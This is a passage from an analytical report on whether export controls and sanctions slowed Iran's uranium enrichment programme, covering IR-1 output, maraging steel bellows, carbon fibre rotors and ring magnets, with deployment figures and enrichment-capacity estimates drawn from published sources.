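- lubricants that resist uranium hexafluoride.

The Panel notes that the control lists did not cover the ring magnets, the motor alloy or the lubricants. It also cites an official of the Zangger Committee, who said that 90 per cent of Iran's purchases fell below the control thresholds. That figure comes from a single official. If it is roughly right, the lists may still have pushed Iran towards lower-grade goods, even where they did not reduce the quantity it bought.

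Some orders may not have reflected a shortage. The Panel found that Iran's buyers were seeking items that might not match its current needs, perhaps to build up stocks. It also saw Iran increasingly looking for technology and know-how to improve production at home. Ten years later, Voûte and Lincy judged that the items on the list were probably no longer chokepoints, although Iran might still need some foreign machine tools, magnets and oils.

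### What 0.8 SWU a year costs

An IR-1 produces about 0.8 SWU a year in operating plants, a figure that Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) derives from output data in IAEA reports. Iran has claimed 2 to 3 SWU. Units may explain some of the gap, because Iran Watch suspects that Iran's claims for later models count the mass of uranium hexafluoride instead of uranium, which inflates the result by almost half. Even with that correction, the IR-1 claim would be roughly twice the real output.

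The IR-2m, the next machine Iran produced in quantity, has no comparable record from these years. Iran Watch estimates its capacity at 4 to 5 SWU a year, based on Pakistan's P-2. Voûte and Lincy cite experts who put it at 3 to 4, while Iran claims 6. The figure of 5 in the comparison below is therefore an estimate and may be too high.

| Machine | Capacity in SWU a year | Machines needed for 5,000 SWU a year |
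|---|---|---|
| IR-1, from plant output | 0.8 | 6,250 |
| IR-2m, low estimate | 3 | 1,667 |
| IR-2m, estimate based on the P-2 | 5 | 1,000 |
| IR-2m, Iranian claim | 6 | 833 |

The SWU formula gives about 193 SWU for each kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium, assuming natural uranium feed and 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the waste. A plant of 5,000 SWU could therefore make about 26 kg a year, roughly enough for one simple bomb. With IR-1s, the state has to build, balance and maintain 6,250 machines, and find a set of bearings for each. A control that confines a state to a poor machine therefore increases the number of scarce parts it needs.

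The IR-1's low output hampers a civil programme much more than a weapons programme. A large power reactor uses about 25 tons of low-enriched uranium a year. Enriching that much to 4 per cent takes about 132,000 SWU, the annual output of 165,000 IR-1s. Even the 50,000 machines planned for Natanz would have supplied less than a third of one reactor's fuel. The low output therefore kept Iran far from fuelling reactors, the plant's stated purpose, but did not keep it from getting close to a weapon. By mid-2013 Iran had so much low-enriched uranium that, according to a later American estimate, it could have enriched enough of it for a weapon within two or three months.

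Supplier controls caused only part of this loss of quality. The P-1 was an old design that had also given Pakistan trouble, and some of the IR-1's poor performance comes from the design and its aluminium rotors. Controls contributed mainly by leaving Iran with Khan's network as its supplier. The IR-1s may also have suffered from uneven materials and workmanship. In 2007 the main plant was taking in less gas than it was designed to, but inexperienced operators could explain that as easily as bad parts could.

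### Official claims that sanctions slowed Iran

In December 2006 the UN Security Council turned voluntary export controls into binding sanctions on Iran. In June 2010 it tightened the sanctions and set up a Panel of Experts to monitor them. The Panel reported in May 2011 that sanctions "are slowing Iran's nuclear programme", but did not say by how much.

The claim rested mainly on meetings that the Panel's eight experts had held over about six months with officials from sixteen states, several of which had information about Iran's purchases. The Panel had inspected only one seized shipment of nuclear-related goods, rolls of bronze wire mesh that were probably meant for distilling heavy water and had nothing to do with centrifuges. It acknowledged that one case could not give a full picture of Iran's purchasing. Three quarters of UN members had not filed the required reports on how they were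 carrying out the latest sanctions.

American officials made a narrower claim, reported in Arms Control Today's *Sanctions Seen Slowing Iran Nuclear Work*, that Iran had difficulty importing some critical items, such as carbon fibre for its new machines. This is plausible, but it rests on the officials' own word and does not concern the IR-1, which uses no carbon fibre.

The UN Panel of Experts was more careful a year later. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2012) states that Iran had built and operated more than 9,500 IR-1s despite the sanctions, and that some of its difficulties in advancing enrichment "may be" due to sanctions. The Panel drew much of its evidence from the slow arrival of advanced machines, but accepted that design flaws, manufacturing limits or other shortages might also explain the delay. It concluded that sanctions were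 slowing the expansion of "some aspects" of Iran's nuclear fuel work.

According to the record of a UN Security Council meeting in June 2012, the Panel's coordinator also said that sanctions had slowed the programmes "by increasing the cost of procuring certain items". Iran's growing number of centrifuges suggests that it was willing to pay the higher prices.

The number of IR-1s is the best available check on these claims. Between November 2007 and early 2012, Iran added an average of about 130 machines a month. From then until summer 2013, under the strictest UN sanctions, it added more than 450 a month. The earlier average understates production because Iran also had to replace machines lost to breakdowns and sabotage. The later one may reflect parts made or bought before 2010. Still, it is hard to see a strong effect of sanctions on the IR-1 in these numbers. The Panel's case is stronger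 for the advanced machines, which needed materials that Iran could not yet make well.

Iranian officials' statements are no more reliable. In April 2011 the first vice-president said that sanctions had not affected the country's progress, but in February 2012 the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, called them "painful and crippling". Neither man was describing centrifuge production, and the damage to Iran's economy was much easier to see than any damage to its workshops.

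By 2015 the Panel had even less evidence, because states were reporting very few violations. The UN Panel of Experts (2015) suggested that Iran might have reduced its prohibited activities, or that governments might have been withholding reports to protect the nuclear negotiations. A fall in reported purchases is therefore not enough to show that Iran needed less from abroad.

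## Bellows and maraging steel in Iran

By the summer of 2013, Iran had installed 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges but little more than a thousand of the more productive IR-2m. The IR-2m needs a bellows made of maraging steel, which few countries can make well. This is the best evidence in the Iranian record that control of a single material held back production. But it is circumstantial, and any steel shortage probably lasted much longer than the delay it caused.

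### Forming the part and making the steel

Iran could form bellows in large numbers. The IR-1 also has maraging steel bellows, which join its short aluminium tubes. Unless Iran smuggled in far more parts than the 2,000 or so it admitted to importing, it must have made nearly all the bellows in its IR-1s.

Making maraging steel is a separate skill from forming bellows. A workshop that forms bellows needs machines that shape thin metal evenly and operators who have practised on them, but its steel can come from anywhere. A steelworks must get the alloy's composition right and keep out impurities that would weaken it. Burkhard and Albright, in *Further Indications of Iran’s Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel*, call this a difficult process that eludes many countries, particularly at the high grade that Iran's advanced centrifuges need. A country that imports its steel can therefore make all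 its own bellows, but only until its stock of steel runs out.

The difference in grade may explain how Iran found steel for so many IR-1s and still ran short for the IR-2m. The IR-1's aluminium rotor spins more slowly, so its bellows is under less stress and a weaker steel may be good enough. Replacing failed IR-1s also used up steel. Their failure rate often exceeded 20 per cent a year, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2021). About 9,000 IR-1s were operating at Natanz in 2013, so a 20 per cent rate would mean some 1,800 failures a year, many of which probably wrecked the bellows. This demand disappeared under the 2015 nuclear deal, when Iran replaced failed IR-1s from storage.

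### From steel rotors to carbon fibre

The IR-2m descends from Pakistan's P-2, which was based on a German design with rotor tubes and bellows of maraging steel. Iran never put an all-steel version into production. The UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2012) dates the change of material to 2002, when a contractor working on the design decided that Iran could not make maraging steel cylinders with bellows and went ahead with a shorter rotor of carbon fibre composite. The new rotor was subcritical, so it needed no bellows.

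The contractor said carbon fibre was chosen because Iran could not make the part. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) instead attributes the choice to trouble buying the steel. Both may be true, since an all-steel rotor needs far more steel than a bellows and is also hard to form. By 2009 Iran had learned to put a steel bellows into an advanced centrifuge, so from then on the supply of steel is the more likely constraint.

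Iran installed the first of the short machines, the IR-2, in 2008 and dropped it a year later for two longer ones, the IR-2m and the IR-4. Both have carbon fibre rotor tubes joined by a bellows. The only difference Voûte and Lincy could find between them is that the IR-2m's bellows is steel and the IR-4's is carbon fibre. Iran seems to have developed both at once as insurance. Steel bellows were easier to make, while carbon fibre ones would end Iran's dependence on the steel, though not on controlled fibre.

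| Machine | Rotor tubes | Bellows | Estimated SWU a year in a full cascade | Installed, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | Aluminium | Maraging steel | 0.5 to 1 | 7,260 |
| IR-2m | Carbon fibre | Maraging steel | 3.67 | 7,060 |
| IR-4 | Carbon fibre | Carbon fibre | 3.3 | 4,321 |
| IR-6 | Carbon fibre | Carbon fibre, with metal on trial from 2021 | about 5.25 | 3,256 |

The output estimates come from the Institute for Science and International Security, and the numbers of centrifuges installed come from Iran Watch, which estimated some of them from the number of cascades.

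### A third of the planned machines

Iran completed a full cascade of IR-2ms at its pilot plant in October 2011 and began installing them in the main plant at Natanz in early 2013. In March of that year the head of its atomic energy organisation, Fereydoon Abbasi Davani, said the production line was complete and 3,000 new-generation centrifuges were in production, according to AFP's *Iran confirms plans for 3,000 modern centrifuges* (2013). By August the main plant had six cascades, about 1,000 machines, and Iran had prepared the floor for twelve more. All eighteen would have held about 3,000 machines, the number announced. But Iran added no more IR-2ms to the plant before the 2015 deal.

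The Institute for Science and International Security infers that Iran may have had trouble obtaining tightly controlled materials from abroad, and that this limited the number of IR-2ms. The inference rests mainly on what Iran installed after it began to break the deal's limits in 2019. By August 2021 the main plant was back to its 2013 total of six IR-2m cascades, while IR-4 and IR-6 deployments were growing beyond anything Iran had fielded before. The Institute thinks Iran was better at getting round the controls on materials for those two models. Iran's attempted purchases also lend some support. By 2012 several governments had given the UN Panel of Experts lists of goods Iran was seeking, which included maraging steel.

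This is a reasonable inference from a pattern, but there is no conclusive evidence for it, such as a witness or an inventory showing that rotor tubes piled up for lack of bellows. Burkhard and Albright, who both worked on the Institute's survey, themselves refer to "speculation" that the steel was the bottleneck.

Politics explains much of the same pattern. Iran did not use its six cascades to enrich uranium in 2013, which would be odd for a government that was short of machines and wanted more. That November it signed an interim agreement that froze the expansion of its plants, and the 2015 deal sharply reduced the number of advanced centrifuges installed. These agreements are enough to explain why the IR-2m did not spread from late 2013 until 2019, so a steel shortage helps to explain only the months before the interim agreement and the years after 2019.

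### Did Iran simply prefer later models?

Iran may have neglected the IR-2m because the IR-6 was better. The IR-6 can replace older machines in Iran's existing cascade piping, and the Institute estimates that it does over 40 per cent more enrichment work than an IR-2m. When Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, it used IR-4s and IR-6s, although it had more experience of running the IR-2m in cascades. It might have made the same choice even with ample maraging steel.

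With plenty of maraging steel, Iran would have had less reason to build the IR-4, which does about 10 per cent less work than the IR-2m on the same estimates and has a bellows that is much harder to make. Iran could have built it as practice for the IR-6, which it had declared also had carbon fibre bellows. But it would hardly have needed hundreds of IR-4s for practice, and it had about 500 by August 2021.

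Iran then went back to the older machine. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2022), in *Updated Highlights of Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges for December 2022*, report that it installed 1,566 IR-2ms in the main plant that autumn. By May 2025, just before the Israeli and American strikes, the IR-2m was the most numerous of Iran's advanced centrifuges. Iran had clearly not rejected the model, so something else had kept the numbers down earlier.

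Disappointment with the IR-6 could account for the return. In July 2022, *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development* (Albright and Burkhard 2022) put the centrifuge's output at about two thirds of what had been expected from a full cascade, and attributed the shortfall to either the design or a lack of high-quality components. Two thirds of 5.25 SWU is 3.5 SWU, slightly less than the output of an IR-2m. Iran may therefore have preferred the IR-6 until about 2022 and then changed its mind for reasons unrelated to steel. This explanation fits the IR-2m and IR-6 numbers nearly as well as a shortage does. The IR-4 makes a shortage the slightly more likely explanation.

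### Replacing steel with carbon fibre

Iran took a long time to get the carbon fibre bellows right. It began testing the IR-2m and IR-4 together in early 2009, but the first full IR-4 cascade was not in place until November 2013, two years after the first full IR-2m cascade. Since the machines are otherwise so alike, the bellows probably caused much of that gap. In 2012 the UN Panel already suspected that the bellows were delaying the IR-4, though it also allowed for other causes.

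Eight years later, Iran still had this difficulty, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. It was concentrating on designs with a single carbon fibre bellows, because a rotor with two or more is harder to develop. It also kept deploying short machines that need no bellows. Leaving out the bellows roughly halves the output. Iran Watch's low estimate for the IR-6s, a short version of the IR-6, is 3 SWU a year, against 6 SWU for the full-length machine.

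Once the substitute worked, however, Iran lost little performance by using it. A plant of 5,000 SWU a year would need about 1,515 IR-4s instead of about 1,360 IR-2ms, an increase of 11 per cent. That difference is small compared with the several thousand IR-1s the same plant would need. The controls seem mostly to have delayed Iran and required more engineering work.

Iran turned back towards metal bellows in January 2021. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that inspectors verified on 23 January that Iran had started making them for the IR-6, only for testing, and planned to reinforce them with carbon fibre. The inspectors did not name the metal, but Burkhard and Albright consider maraging steel the most logical choice.

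They also point to a Farsi translation of a British textbook on maraging steel. An Iranian university announced the translation in March 2021 with a description that stressed nuclear uses, and one of the two translators later headed a research institute within Iran's atomic energy organisation. The book is weak evidence because it does not appear to explain how to make the steel, and universities translate textbooks for many reasons.

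The trial of metal bellows is better evidence. Engineers who were satisfied with carbon fibre would have had little reason to return to maraging steel, a scarce material they had spent a decade avoiding. The trial therefore suggests that carbon fibre bellows were still unreliable, or too slow to make in large numbers. It also suggests that Iran expected to have enough steel, since redesigning its most promising centrifuge around a metal it could not get would have made little sense.

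It is uncertain where Iran would get that steel. Voûte and Lincy reported in November 2021 that several organisations in Iran were running production lines for it, and thought it was probably no longer a chokepoint. The Institute's survey, published ten days later, still treated the steel as a chokepoint. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a production line may make steel that is good enough for other industries but not for a fast rotor. In July 2022 Burkhard and Albright called it "a public mystery" whether Iran could make the high-grade steel or had found a foreign supplier. They thought Iran was doing, or planning to do, one or both.

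Carbon fibre bellows proved workable. By May 2025 Iran had installed more than 4,300 IR-4 centrifuges, and about 2,500 of them were enriching uranium. By then it had avoided the steel shortage in one centrifuge model and apparently overcome it in another.

### What inspectors counted under the 2015 deal

The 2015 deal placed special controls on rotor tubes and bellows. Iran had to declare how many it made and held, and inspectors checked the stock and continuously monitored manufacturing. They also had to verify that the tubes and bellows matched the centrifuge designs in the deal, a task the IAEA (2025) lists among its former duties.

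The choice suggests that negotiators thought these parts limited how many centrifuges Iran could build. Counting casings would have revealed little about how many centrifuges worked, because Iran had once had thousands of empty casings. Every centrifuge needs a rotor tube, and long ones also need bellows. Both parts are so specialised that a workshop making them in large numbers is almost certainly supplying an enrichment plant.

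Continuous monitoring makes more sense as a precaution against a country that could already form centrifuge parts and might obtain maraging steel than as a sign that negotiators thought the steel was scarce. If they had been sure that Iran could not get it, they would have had less need to watch the workshops that used it.

Counting the parts did not limit their production for long. By February 2021 the IAEA had verified that Iran was using the monitored equipment to make rotor tubes and bellows for cascades that the deal did not allow. Iran stopped applying the deal's monitoring measures that month, though a temporary arrangement kept some in place, and in June 2022 it removed the agency's surveillance equipment. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and bellows and could not restore that knowledge. Outsiders therefore cannot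 tell where the IR-2ms of autumn 2022 came from, and their origin is the most important fact for dating the end of the shortage.

### How long the shortage lasted

Albright and his co-authors considered two possible origins for those machines. Iran might have made them after 2018. Or, before the deal took effect, it might have made all 3,000 IR-2ms that Abbasi Davani spoke of, installed about 1,000 and hidden the rest. In August 2022 they had written in *Iran's Latest Advanced Centrifuge Deployment* that newly built IR-2ms would indicate that Iran had overcome its difficulty in buying or making maraging steel components.

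A hidden stock is a serious possibility. The 1,566 new machines and the six cascades already in place add up to about 2,600, within the suspected 3,000. Sabotage at two centrifuge workshops had also cut Iran's production of advanced machines to several hundred a year by late 2021, so 1,566 of one model was a great many to build the following year. Albright and Heinonen (2017) had warned in *Is Iran Mass Producing Advanced Gas Centrifuge Components?* that Iran might already have stored many components and raw materials, after the head of its nuclear programme said that it could start mass production at short notice.

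If the stock existed, Iran had enough steel for its whole 2013 plan, and the chokepoint did not delay that plan. The new machines would then show only that Iran had decided to deploy them.

If the machines were new, Iran probably made most of their bellows after February 2021. Inspectors were watching its declared workshops before then, and a large run of IR-2m bellows would have been hard to hide from them. The shortage would then have lasted eight or nine years, from 2013 until 2021 or 2022. This assumes that Iran wanted the full 3,000 machines in 2013 and that a lack of steel stopped it, neither of which is certain.

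The chokepoint therefore lasted between zero and nine years, and had almost certainly ended by May 2025. Even if Iran had started with 3,000 hidden or installed IR-2ms, it must have built at least another 4,000 to reach the 7,060 that Iran Watch counts, and each would have needed a bellows. This conclusion would be wrong only if Iran had quietly switched to bellows made of another material, and there is no sign that it did.

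The delay to Iran's enrichment capacity was shorter than the steel shortage. In terms of the earlier formula, Iran needed the steel in 2013 (n) and, on the longer estimate, took eight or nine years to find it (w). But its agreements with foreign governments kept it from adding IR-2ms to its main plant until late 2020 (r), however much steel it had. The delay was therefore (2013 + 8 or 9) − 2020, or one to two years, unless Iran had a hidden stock, in which case it was zero. Even the one-to-two-year figure is probably too high, because Iran was installing IR-4s and IR-6s in the meantime.

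Without the agreements, r would have been 2013, and the same shortage might have delayed the IR-2m for the full eight or nine years. The shortage might also have ended sooner, since a government free to install the machines would have had more reason to look for steel.

These figures leave out the delay that the steel problem caused before 2013. Iran took about seven years from the contractor's decision in 2002 to test the IR-2m. The suspension of enrichment work accounts for about two of those years, and the IR-1 was the more urgent project throughout, so there is no good way to tell how many of the rest were due to steel. The denial has been complete in the narrow sense that Iran never fielded an all-steel P-2, but it pushed Iran towards carbon fibre, which allows a faster rotor than steel.

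## Carbon fibre rotors in Iran

By Iran Watch's figures, Iran had about 14,700 centrifuges with carbon fibre rotors just before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. Nearly half were IR-2ms, and almost all the rest were IR-4s and IR-6s. Supplier states controlled high-strength carbon fibre throughout, so this is the clearest case in the Iranian record of a substitute that worked. But the IR-6 produced much less than outsiders expected, and there is no public proof that Iran can make fibre good enough for a rotor.

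### A scarce metal and a widely traded fibre

Iran did not begin work on Pakistan's P-2 design until 2002 because it lacked staff. The contractor that switched the design to carbon fibre made and spun a small number of composite rotors over the next year or so. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2008), carbon fibre rotors cost less to make than maraging steel tubes and can turn faster, so a short machine might match the output of the longer P-2.

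Iran also had engineers who knew how to work with composites. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, cited Iran's missile programme to argue that this expertise could easily be applied to centrifuge production, and that supply controls were outdated. That was a fair forecast about shaping rotors, but it didn't address where Iran would get the fibre.

Carbon fibre goes into aircraft, cars, golf clubs and fishing rods, whereas maraging steel has no comparable consumer market. Few firms make the strongest grades of carbon fibre, but many more buy them and have some left over. In 2012 people in the industry told the UN Panel of Experts that rapid growth in demand had led to surpluses, and some governments were asking companies to keep the excess out of a second-hand market. The international customs code gave every grade the same number, so trade records could not show which shipments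 contained the controlled kind.

Controls still hindered Iran. One government told the Panel about an attempt to buy two tons of high-grade fibre, and another had stopped a shipment of carbon fibre bound for Iran, whose grade and purpose the Panel did not know. Voûte and Lincy found that Iran kept seeking high-grade fibre and the machines that wind it until at least 2013. Even with carbon fibre rotors, centrifuges still need high-strength aluminium or maraging steel for some smaller parts.

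### What Iran's fibre factories could make

In August 2011 Iran's defence minister, Ahmad Vahidi, opened what state media called the country's first carbon fibre factory. He said Iran had decided to make the material because it "faced challenges" in buying it abroad, according to the Associated Press' *Iran launches production of banned carbon fiber* (2011). He also said the shortage had caused a bottleneck in advanced defence systems. Iran Times' *Military says it's making sanctioned carbon fiber* notes that he mentioned rocket motors, aircraft parts and light weapons, but not centrifuges. Some observers suspected the announcement was a ruse to make foreign purchases look unnecessary.

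Even if the announcement was true, it settled very little, because a country that can make carbon fibre may be unable to make it strong enough for a rotor, or may be able to make rotor-grade fibre in a laboratory but not by the ton.

Iran could make some carbon fibre, but probably only from imported precursor. The precursor is usually a synthetic polymer, which a factory heats until little but carbon remains. King's College London's *Iran's second 'carbon fibre production plant' revealed* (2015) points out that footage of the 2011 factory showed no equipment for making precursor. The same was true of a second factory, which opened in March 2015. Both were better described as conversion plants, which turn precursor into fibre.

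The evidence on the fibre's grade is less favourable to Iran. Specialists who watched the 2011 footage for the UN Panel judged the fibre unsuitable for centrifuges. The 2015 factory was supposed to make an ordinary grade, which suits missile parts and sporting goods and which the Nuclear Suppliers Group does not control. King's College London concluded that Iran was most likely not yet producing the grade its rotors needed. The footage is limited evidence, because the defence ministry chose what to show. But the government televised two openings, so it would have had good reason to show a better production line if it had one.

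Iranian media reported that the 2015 factory could make 150 tonnes of carbon fibre a year. Centrifuges need far less than that. In *Iranian Atomic Energy Organization Attempted Carbon Fiber Procurement*, Albright and Stricker (2016) reported that Iran's atomic agency had tried to buy "tons" of controlled fibre after the nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, and that the supplier and its government refused. Albright and Stricker saw no need for the purchase, because the agency already had enough fibre to replace the rotors of its existing advanced machines and would need no more for several years.

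A programme that uses so little fibre can run for a long time on one successful purchase, so fibre is a poor chokepoint even when most purchases fail. The attempted purchase also casts doubt on domestic production, because the agency that built the centrifuges still wanted foreign fibre five years after Vahidi's announcement. It may have been stockpiling while trade was opening up, as Albright and Stricker feared, but a buyer with a reliable domestic factory would be unlikely to have risked a dispute over the deal just to build up stocks.

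### Rotors from unmonitored fibre

The deal tried to limit rotor production by controlling the supply of carbon fibre. A decision of January 2016 required Iran to take the fibre for its rotor tubes from a designated store that the IAEA monitored. Inspectors could then compare the fibre leaving the store with the tubes the workshops produced. FDD (2019), a Washington research institute, cites the decision in a list of Iranian violations.

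On 5 September 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would drop all the deal's limits on centrifuge research. By 24 September inspectors had verified that Iran was making rotor tubes with some carbon fibre from outside the monitored supply, according to the IAEA's *September 2019 Board Report* (2019). The agency could still track the tubes because it was watching the manufacturing process, but it could not track the fibre in them. It did not state whether Iran had made the fibre or imported it.

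Less than three weeks is very little time to find a willing seller, ship controlled fibre and put it into production, so Iran probably had the material already. It could have come from purchases before the deal, smuggling during it or a factory that no outsider had assessed. The first two seem more likely, given what specialists thought of the known factories.

Deployment was much slower than the start of this work.

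| Date | IR-4 | IR-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | First tests | First version reportedly built |
| Late 2013 | 164 | Single machines and small cascades |
| August 2021 | About 500 | 164 in the pilot plant |
| November 2022 | About 510 | More than 1,000 |
| May 2025 | 4,321 | 3,256 |

Iran tested the IR-6 on a small scale from 2013 until early 2020, as the deal required, then moved to a cascade of 72 machines and to one of 135 by June. In August 2022 Iran announced three new cascades that raised the total from about 500 machines to over 1,000, Albright and colleagues reported, though Iran was behind its own schedule by then. The number of IR-4s hardly grew between August 2021 and November 2022, then rose more than eightfold over the next two and a half years.

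Iran's total number of advanced centrifuges, across all models, rose from about 2,100 in November 2021 to 14,700 in May 2025, an average increase of 300 a month. Many of these numbers are estimates from counts of cascades. They agree reasonably well with the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025), which gives a total of nearly 13,355 three months earlier. Since every advanced centrifuge needed carbon fibre rotor tubes, Iran must have had enough rotor-grade fibre for many thousands of machines, wherever it came from.

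### Foreign fibre for missiles in 2025

In the same month as that count, the United States sanctioned a network, most of it in China and Hong Kong, that it accused of supplying Iran's missile programme with carbon fibre, precursor and manufacturing equipment. The State Department's announcement, reproduced as Iran Watch's *Imposing Sanctions on China- and Iran-based Entities and Individuals* (2025), also describes an Iranian effort to "indigenize" production. Omar, in *US sanctions target Iran-China network behind missile program*, counts six people and twelve entities. According to the military news site SpaceWar, three of the people worked for a Chinese firm that had exported precursor to an Iranian company already under sanctions.

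If the accusation is right, Iran still depended on foreign suppliers at every stage of production fourteen years after its first factory opened. The purchases of finished fibre are the strongest evidence of this, because a country with two factories and enough precursor would need to import fibre only if the factories made too little or made it too poorly. This fits King's College London's description of conversion plants. The accuser is a government pursuing a "maximum pressure" campaign, but it named particular firms and goods.

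Iran still depended on imported carbon fibre in 2026. The American broadcaster VOA reported sanctions on a currency exchanger in Tehran who had handled payments for carbon fibre and motors that Iran wanted for missiles and drones. The US Treasury Department's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Missile and UAV Procurement Networks* describes Iran's efforts by then to rebuild missile production after heavy losses, so its demand for fibre was probably unusually high.

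None of this shows that the centrifuge programme was short of fibre, because missile production can use large amounts of ordinary grades, while centrifuges use small amounts of a strong grade. The sanctions are good evidence that Iran had not become self-sufficient in making fibre. The 14,700 machines are a better guide to how many rotors it could build, for which the sanctions are poor evidence.

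### Why the IR-6 fell short

Albright and Burkhard, whose estimate of July 2022 put the IR-6 at about two thirds of its expected output in a cascade, also found that it was producing about half of what theory predicts for a single machine. The two fractions can be combined:

actual output ≈ 1/2 × theoretical output ≈ 2/3 × expected cascade output

so expected cascade output ≈ 3/4 × theoretical output

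The analysts had therefore already allowed for losing a quarter of the theoretical output, because machines in a large cascade never run as well as a single machine on a test stand. If the expected output was the 5.25 SWU a year given in the Institute for Science and International Security's 2021 survey, the theoretical output was about 7 SWU and the actual output about 3.5. The gap between expected and actual output, 1.75 SWU a year per machine, still has to be explained.

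Iran claims 10 SWU for the IR-6. If that figure is based on the mass of uranium hexafluoride, as Iran Watch suspects, dividing by 1.47 gives 6.8. This is close to the theoretical 7, so Iran may be honestly reporting a theoretical figure in an unusual unit. Applying the same conversion to the other models gives a rough comparison.

| Machine | Iranian claim, SWU a year | Claim divided by 1.47 | Estimated output in a cascade | Output as a share of corrected claim |
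|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | 6 | 4.1 | 3.67 | 90% |
| IR-4 | 6 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 81% |
| IR-6 | 10 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 51% |

The IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 all have carbon fibre rotor tubes, but on these estimates only the IR-6 fell far short. This suggests that poor fibre was not the whole problem. Something about the IR-6 must have made it more sensitive to the material or caused a separate problem.

Low rotor speed is one possible explanation for the gap in the IR-6's output. Its rotor is wider than the IR-4's, so the wall moves faster at the same rate of rotation and needs a stronger material. Under the practical rule that output rises with the square of wall speed, a rotor running 18 per cent too slowly would lose a third of its output. Under Dirac's fourth-power rule, running 10 per cent too slowly would have the same effect. The greatest safe speed rises with the square root of strength over density,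 so a composite between a fifth and a third weaker for its weight than the designers had planned could account for the entire gap. Fibre that was adequate for the IR-4 might easily be that much too weak for the IR-6.

The Institute's survey gives some support to this. Longer rotors accounted for most of the gain in output from one advanced Iranian model to the next, and the machines generally ran below the speeds that carbon fibre permits. An explainer from the US Institute of Peace's Iran Primer, based on an Iran Watch report, also says that parts made in Iran may be of lower quality.

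But the survey also describes an experimental short machine, the IR-s, whose theoretical output implied a wall speed much closer to what carbon fibre can withstand. Short machines have no bellows, so if Iran's fibre could survive such speeds in the IR-s, the limit in the longer machines was more likely the bellows or the difficulty of keeping a long, jointed rotor stable. Iran's trial of metal bellows in the IR-6, which Burkhard and Albright took as a possible design change, also suggests that its engineers thought the joint was the problem. The IR-s is weak evidence, since its high output was theoretical and Iran had no IR-s machines installed at its declared plants in May 2025.

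Iran's use of the IR-6 may also explain part of the loss, since a cascade set up to make highly enriched uranium may get less output from the same rotors. The Institute had warned in 2021 that average output could fall in such cascades or when centrifuges broke, and Iran was using IR-6s to enrich to 60 per cent.

The bellows and the rotor's design probably explain more of the missing output than the fibre does. These causes overlap, however, because Iran had adopted a carbon fibre bellows to avoid using steel. A designer with free access to maraging steel and the best fibre might never have had the problem. But good fibre alone would not have made the IR-6 match Western machines. Urenco could buy whatever it wanted, and it still took decades to get from 1 SWU a year to nearly 100.

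### How long the control held

Export controls never stopped Iran from getting enough carbon fibre for experiments. It had test rotors by 2003 and the first IR-2s at Natanz in 2008, as soon as the programme had recovered from its suspension and got the IR-1 running.

For the first thousand machines, a fibre shortage could have caused at most four years of delay, from the first tests of the IR-2m and IR-4 in early 2009 to the arrival of IR-2ms in the main plant in early 2013. Iran spent much of that time on testing that any new centrifuge requires. The IR-2m went from first tests to a full cascade in less than three years, while the IR-1 had taken almost seven, or about five without the suspension. Iran's greater experience by then accounts for some of the difference, but the comparison gives no sign of a long wait for fibre. A delay of about a year is plausible, though there may have been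 none. Any such delay can't be added to one from the steel shortage, because the IR-2m needed both materials in the same years.

Iran's agreements limited its centrifuge numbers between late 2013 and 2019. By September 2019 Iran was making rotors from unmonitored carbon fibre, but the largest growth in centrifuge numbers came only after November 2022. A shortage of fibre may have contributed to the slow growth in those three years, but sabotage at the centrifuge workshops is a better-documented cause, and Iran was also still testing the IR-6 in cascades.

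The controls held back domestic production for much longer. Iran apparently could not make rotor-grade fibre in 2015, and it was still buying fibre, precursor and equipment abroad in 2025. Its lack of domestic production had stopped mattering to the enrichment programme years earlier.

The loss in performance is easier to estimate than the delay. Had suppliers sold maraging steel freely, Iran would probably have copied the all-steel P-2, whose capacity Voûte and Lincy put at 5 to 6 SWU a year. With the same loss of a quarter in a cascade, each P-2 would produce between 3.8 and 4.5 SWU a year. The IR-4 produces 3.3, which is about 12 to 27 per cent less. For the IR-6, the controls could account for at most the unexplained shortfall of a third from its expected output. In that case, a plant of 5,000 SWU a year would need about 1,430 machines instead of 950.

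Losing a third of the expected output would be expensive for a fuel company but would set a weapons programme back only slightly. The Institute calculated in 2021 that about 650 IR-6s, starting from Iran's stocks of 20 and 60 per cent enriched uranium, could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in about a month. At two thirds of the expected output, the same number of machines would take six weeks, or about 975 machines could do it in a month. Iran had more than three times that many by May 2025. In February 2025, *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production* (Caves and Lincy, 2025) called for much tighter export controls on missile and drone parts but conceded, on enrichment, that "no export restrictions could prevent" Iran from producing the material for a small arsenal.

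## Ring magnets

Iran's centrifuges need ring magnets to steady the top of the rotor, whatever the rotor is made of. There is little sign that a shortage of these magnets held up an Iranian plant for long. Around 2002 and 2003 suppliers cancelled Iranian orders for tens of thousands of them, yet by the summer of 2013 Iran had installed more than 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges. Magnets had looked like a chokepoint because Iran sought them abroad and a UN panel counted them among the items Iran found hard to make.

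### Centrifuge magnets and loudspeaker magnets

In LobeLog's *Q&A on the Iranian Nuclear Crisis with Yousaf Butt*, the physicist explains that magnets of the kind the IR-1 can use also go into loudspeakers, electric motors, car radiator fans and military field telephones. If governments required a licence for every ring magnet, officials would have to search an enormous volume of ordinary trade for a few thousand suspicious magnets.

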